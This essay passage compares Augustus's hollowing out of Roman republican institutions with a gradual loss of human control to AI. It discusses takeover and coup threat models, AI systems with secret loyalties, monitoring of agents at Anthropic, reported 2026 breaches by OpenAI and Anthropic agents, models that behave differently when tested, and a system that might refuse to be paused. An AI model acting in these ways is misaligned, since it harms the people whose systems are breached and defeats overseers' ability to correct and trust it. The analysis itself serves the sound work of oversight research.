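**Institutions may keep their forms after losing control.** The comparison with Rome is much better on this point. Anyone who checked only whether Rome still had consuls and a Senate would have missed its change to a monarchy. A country could likewise keep its parliament, elections and courts after AI systems had become the source of nearly every real decision.

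Despite the republican forms, Romans knew who ruled them, because they knew his name and saw his face on their coins. A collection of AI systems that advised ministers, approved loans and managed supplies would have no single name or face. People might therefore take longer to recognise an AI takeover than the Romans took to recognise a monarchy, but this is a guess that the Roman evidence cannot confirm.

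AI systems could take over without anyone intending it, but Octavian's career is poor evidence for this because he sought power deliberately. He raised a private army at nineteen, marched on Rome and had his opponents killed.

The senators better fit Kulveit and colleagues' description of people who give up influence through many sensible private decisions. Few senators wanted a monarchy, but many gained by cooperating and risked a lot by refusing. They accepted Augustus's money, stood for the offices he recommended them for and stayed away from meetings where their votes changed little. However, they were responding to a man who had already shown what he could do to his enemies.

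Augustus kept senators in government because he needed their work, while the tribunate, which he could do without, lost its importance. This fits the argument that people have influence when rulers need their labour.

AI could remove several needs that limited Augustus.

| What Augustus needed | How people could use that need | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | They mutinied over discharge and pay | Automated weapons and police would not ask for land |
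| Governors and officials | Senators expected honours and a share in government | AI systems could do the administration |
| Taxpayers | Freedmen rioted before Actium, and senators resisted the inheritance tax | Most revenue could come from AI companies |
| A supporter for each risky order | A soldier or official could refuse | A system might carry out any order its controller gave |

Rulers who no longer needed people would keep the old institutions only if they had some other reason to. Alexander gives three reasons why Native Americans still have some land and legal rights despite losing their wars with the settlers. Enough other Americans came to think that destroying them was wrong. Native Americans could also do more damage in a final conflict than their remaining land was worth. And other minorities support their rights because they fear being next.

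Similar reasons restrained Augustus. Caesar's murder had shown him that senators could hurt him without an army. When he spared the houses beside his forum, he may also have thought that attacking a few owners would frighten everyone else with property in Rome.

Alexander is unsure how far these reasons would protect people from AI. AI systems might not care about human independence, and people could do less damage as the systems grew stronger. He thinks support from other groups is the hardest to predict. If there were many AI systems with different aims, they might find it useful to keep a common framework of laws that also covered humans. In one of his scenarios, the systems own most of the economy, earn money legally and respect something like capitalism and democracy because it suits them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worked at OpenAI when Alexander consulted him, thought something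 like this had about a 5 per cent chance of working.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments should require human oversight of important decisions, tax AI revenue and limit the property that AI systems can own. They regard most such limits as temporary, because companies would have more reason to evade the limits as they became more costly. A law requiring a human signature would preserve the form of human control, but it would preserve actual control only if the signer had the time, knowledge and authority to refuse.

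**The chance to prevent a takeover may disappear before the takeover happens.** In the AI examples, people lose that chance while they still seem to be in charge. In Rome, by contrast, Octavian controlled the armies by 30 BC, but other Romans could still have prevented a lasting monarchy for years afterwards.

Romans had time to learn from defeat. After Actium, they could still hope that the new ruler would die, grow careless or share power. AI systems can be copied, so people could not expect them to die of old age. But a ruler's death does not necessarily restore the powers he took, as the Senate found in AD 14, when Augustus died, and again in AD 41, when Caligula was killed.

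### A person who uses AI to take power

Octavian more closely resembles a person who seizes power with the help of AI than an AI system that seizes it for itself. Tom Davidson distinguishes these two dangers in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. Most people would lose control in both cases, but in the first, one person or a small group would gain it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three conditions that would make a seizure of power easier. The head of a company or government might have an AI workforce loyal only to him, someone might build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people use, or a few people might have sole access to the most powerful systems. Forethought's newsletter article *AI-enabled coups* describes an extreme case in which one person could have millions of superintelligent systems helping him.

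The first condition resembles the oaths and gifts that bound soldiers to Octavian personally. But he had to keep persuading those soldiers, as the mutinies after Actium showed. Hadshar told Qureshi that anyone launching a coup today needs many willing helpers, which limits how extreme the plan can be. A ruler with obedient AI systems would not have to bargain with an army, and would have much less reason than Augustus to keep a Senate.

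The date of such a coup could be clear or very hard to identify. If a president used automated weapons to arrest his opponents, everyone would know the day. The date would be harder to identify if a country's defence systems were secretly loyal to their designer and obeyed the lawful government only until he told them to stop. He would have had effective control from the day they were installed, even though the government gave the orders and nobody had yet disobeyed it. Octavian could not hide his strength in this way, because he had to recruit his soldiers openly.

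Such a ruler might also last longer. Hadshar points out that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union fell partly because they had rivals. If one group dominated the world, there would be no foreign power to defeat it or offer a better example. She also suggests that AI systems might enforce agreements between rulers forever, though she is unsure this is technically possible.

A person who took power with AI might not keep it, however. If he relied on AI systems for information, administration and defence, he could end up like the Senate after Actium, still entitled to make decisions but unable in practice to enforce any that the systems opposed. A human takeover could then become an AI takeover, and there might be no battle to mark when it happened.

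## How a loss of human control to AI might be noticed

If AI systems could gain effective control without a battle, people would need another way to notice it. Counting the jobs AI does would not be enough, because people can delegate work and keep control of it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who hand over decisions may still be able to replace a system, change its objectives or take the decisions back. The danger begins when they can no longer do these things, which could happen while they still hold formal authority.

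*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses a looser standard, arguing that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Airline passengers, for example, cannot fly the plane but still reach the city they chose. As in Rome, the best evidence of a loss of control under either standard would be a failed attempt to refuse.

### The Roman questions applied to AI

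The questions that helped to locate power in Rome can be put to any firm or government that relies on AI.

| Question | Evidence from Rome | What to look for where AI is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Who can command? | Augustus gave orders to Cyrene, which he did not govern | Officials who think a system's advice is wrong but follow it anyway |
| Who pays? | The Senate's finances fell short four times, and Augustus made up the difference | Payments that nobody approves, or services that stop when the system does |
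| Who appoints? | Assemblies elected the men Augustus recommended | Shortlists written by AI from which managers never depart |
| Whose refusal holds? | The consuls of 32 BC left Rome instead of overruling Octavian | Orders to stop that a system ignores, or that managers withdraw because stopping costs too much |

Control by an AI system is hard to observe because the system may never give an order. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains power as its user stops second-guessing it. The system's answers affect how quickly this happens, so it is not enough to check before launch that no single answer can do much harm. An observer could record how often a minister departs from the system's advice and whether the rate falls over the years, but the rate would also fall if the advice improved. The useful cases are those in which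 the minister disagreed but followed the advice anyway, and someone has to record the disagreement at the time.

Some evidence of this kind exists for private life. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large-scale study of AI assistant use, found users treating the AI as an authority and apparently following its complete scripts for personal decisions word for word. Conversations with the potential to disempower users became more common over time in the feedback data, though the reason is uncertain. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which drew on millions of interactions with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), found that the company's programming agent, Claude Code, was working on its own for longer periods. Neither result shows whether an official could still say no to an AI.

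The question about pay is both whether people approve the spending and whether they could manage without the system. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect dependence to become the greater problem. As markets and essential services come to rely on AI, and people lose the skills to run them, switching it off does more and more harm. An unplanned outage would show whether a tax office, for example, can go back to manual work for a week. If it cannot, its officials have no practical alternative to the system, and their right to switch it off is worth much less.

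A manager who signs every employment contract may still be choosing from a list that an AI system drew up, much as Roman voters after AD 5 usually confirmed the candidates put forward by the centuries that voted first. An investigator could check whether anyone left off the list is ever hired.

If AI systems replace police and soldiers, fewer people could stop an unlawful order by refusing to carry it out. Anyone with access to the staff list can count how many such people remain.

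### How much of Claude's development Claude does

An AI company faces an unusual version of the question about appointments, because its current model helps to build the next one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures on this in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

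The figure that attracted most attention was the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads". According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it rose from below 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. The research organisation Epoch AI developed the scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level just below full autonomy, at which AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the work, and Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked with full autonomy.

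The 26 per cent therefore describes supervised work, and the supervision is what matters for control. The index does not show how often supervisors rejected Claude's work, or whether they understood it well enough to do so.

A weakness of this method is that it relies on AI to assess how much of the work AI does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then researched how staff and AI carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how automated they were. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method across the industry. People could check the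 grades by rating a random sample of the 378 most detailed categories themselves.

The rise may also overstate the underlying change. If much of the work was just short of the "leads" level in February, a modest improvement could have raised it to that level.

More recently, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and published its report on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on a set of benchmarks had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It concluded that human researchers were still in control, but saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

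Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated in informal polls and interviews that AI made them about twelve times as productive on average. Six months earlier, in a review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. People's sense of how much AI helps them is a poor guide to how much control they still have.

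Outsiders also have trouble checking METR's work. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that the company had redacted a lot of the November report and that this made METR's work harder to verify, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That may be a good reason, but readers, somewhat like Dio when he wrote about the emperors, have a published version and few ways to test it.

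### Late discoveries in 2026

Three incidents in 2026 suggest how long people can take to notice what an AI system has done. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal, and the company learned of it in August. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to its technical report. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April.

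The delays were at least a month for the Medicare portal and about a week for Hugging Face. Anthropic's disclosure came at least about three months after the earliest breach, although the company may have discovered some of the breaches before announcing them.

All three incidents were contained. No firm or government lost the ability to run its own affairs, and people later established which systems were responsible. The incidents are still useful evidence of how a loss of control might be noticed. In the Hugging Face case, the victim knew about the intrusion before the company whose agents had caused it did. But a gradual loss of influence might leave no victim with a break-in to report.

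The known delays also probably understate the problem, because they exclude incidents that nobody has discovered yet, which have the longest delays. But the known incidents did prompt closer scrutiny. METR's *Featured Research* page lists an independent investigation of the Hugging Face case, dated 26 August. In September OpenAI promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its systems and released six, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*.

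### Proposed measures of human influence

Researchers have suggested ways to catch slower changes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed list for AI companies. It proposes fourteen measures and defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much people and their tools achieve. Kulveit and colleagues suggest broader measures for economies and governments. The table matches some measures from each source to the four questions.

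| Question | Proposed measure | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Who can command? | Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; staff surveys on AI's part in high-stakes decisions | A manager who signs may not know how much the AI decided |
| Who pays? | Amount of AI spending that nobody supervises; computing's share of research budgets | Computing's share also rises when chips become dearer |
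| Who appoints? | Number and seniority of human researchers | A company can keep its staff but stop listening to them |
| Whose refusal holds? | Lists of actions AI may take without approval; share of planted sabotage that monitors catch | Approval may be automatic, and a planted attempt may be easier to catch than a real one |

Chan and colleagues think the measures work best together. If AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, that would be more worrying than either change alone. They also want companies to record how researchers divide their time, which would show whether the hours AI saves go into oversight or into building stronger models. Because some of the figures are commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. Outsiders could estimate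 other figures, such as the number of researchers, from public sources.

For governments, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it, and the part AI plays in courts, policy-making and security. They would also measure AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital. An increase in any of these could mean that AI is helping people or displacing them. The researchers say that telling the two apart is an unsolved problem, as is finding the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised.

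Without known thresholds, a measure can show that human control is changing but not whether it has been lost. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect subtle losses of control before they have ceded authority, and suggests following the same systems over long periods. That would at least produce a record from before the loss. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number between 0 and 1, but say the scale is not calibrated.

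A good measure of people's power could still be a bad goal to give an AI system. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops mathematical measures of people's power to attain their goals and considers AI systems designed to increase it. It lists possible side effects, including that such a system might manipulate people's beliefs or occasionally refuse to let anyone pause it. Its analysis also leaves out people's influence over one another, which is most of what Romans lost or gained under Augustus.

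### Logs and their readers

Investigators of an AI system would have an advantage over historians of Rome, because AI agents leave extensive records of their work, including intermediate steps. Chan and colleagues argue that these records can make the work easier to audit than the same work done by people. Continuous monitoring is also practical for AI agents, whereas human employees would resent it. With such records of the conversations between Augustus and the governor Marcus Primus, the jury at Primus's trial would not have had to choose between the two men's accounts.

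According to Anthropic, about 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A second system examined activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 a week reached human reviewers.

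Business Today reports that one or two transcripts in every thousand are flagged. If that rate and the weekly total refer to the same records, the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and the system sends people about one in every one to two million. What those people learn therefore depends almost entirely on how well AI selects the transcripts they read.

Code presents the same difficulty. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck in Anthropic's programming, and HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that an automated Claude reviewer now checks all proposed changes. Claude may be good at reviewing code, but a reviewer built from the same model as the code's author could miss the same errors. Chan and colleagues add that researchers who stop doing the work themselves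 may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. A record is also only as reliable as the people or systems that can alter it, as with the letters to the Senate that Maecenas and Agrippa could rewrite.

People checking transcripts at random can rule out widespread trouble, but not a rare action with serious consequences. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen transcripts and finds nothing wrong. If one in a hundred were bad, the chance of seeing none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the reviewer could be fairly confident that the true rate was lower. But among 50 million transcripts, a rate just below one in a hundred would still leave almost 500,000 bad ones.

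Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. They would depend less on the company's judgement, though they too would need software to search so many records. They would be more independent if they used tools that Anthropic had not built.

### Rights that nobody uses

If a person approves everything, the record looks the same whether they agree, have stopped reading, or know that an objection would achieve nothing. The consuls of AD 41 found out how little force their formal powers had only when they tried to use them.

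An institution could avoid that kind of surprise by testing its powers. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers instruct an AI system to sabotage a project and count how often the company's monitors catch it. In March 2026, METR published a test of Anthropic's internal monitoring of agents. A ministry could go further and run for a day without its AI systems, or reverse some of their recommendations and check whether staff carried out the reversals. A successful test would leave a dated record that the power to refuse had worked, which historians lack for most of Augustus's reign.

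Tests like these have limits. The sabotage experiments take place in closed environments, and they do not show whether a system would try sabotage without instructions. Advanced models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently, so a system could obey in every drill but disobey in a real dispute. A system with a secret loyalty to its designer could also pass. Drills also become more disruptive as dependence grows. If a ministry cancelled its annual day without AI because it could no longer manage without the system, that would suggest it could no longer use its right to switch the system off.

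Which refusal we test also matters. The tribune's veto that held in 32 BC protected Octavian, who commanded legions, so it was poor evidence that a tribune could refuse him. Similarly, a ministry would learn little about whether it could refuse an AI system by rejecting its advice on a matter that affected neither the system's objectives nor the company that supplied it.
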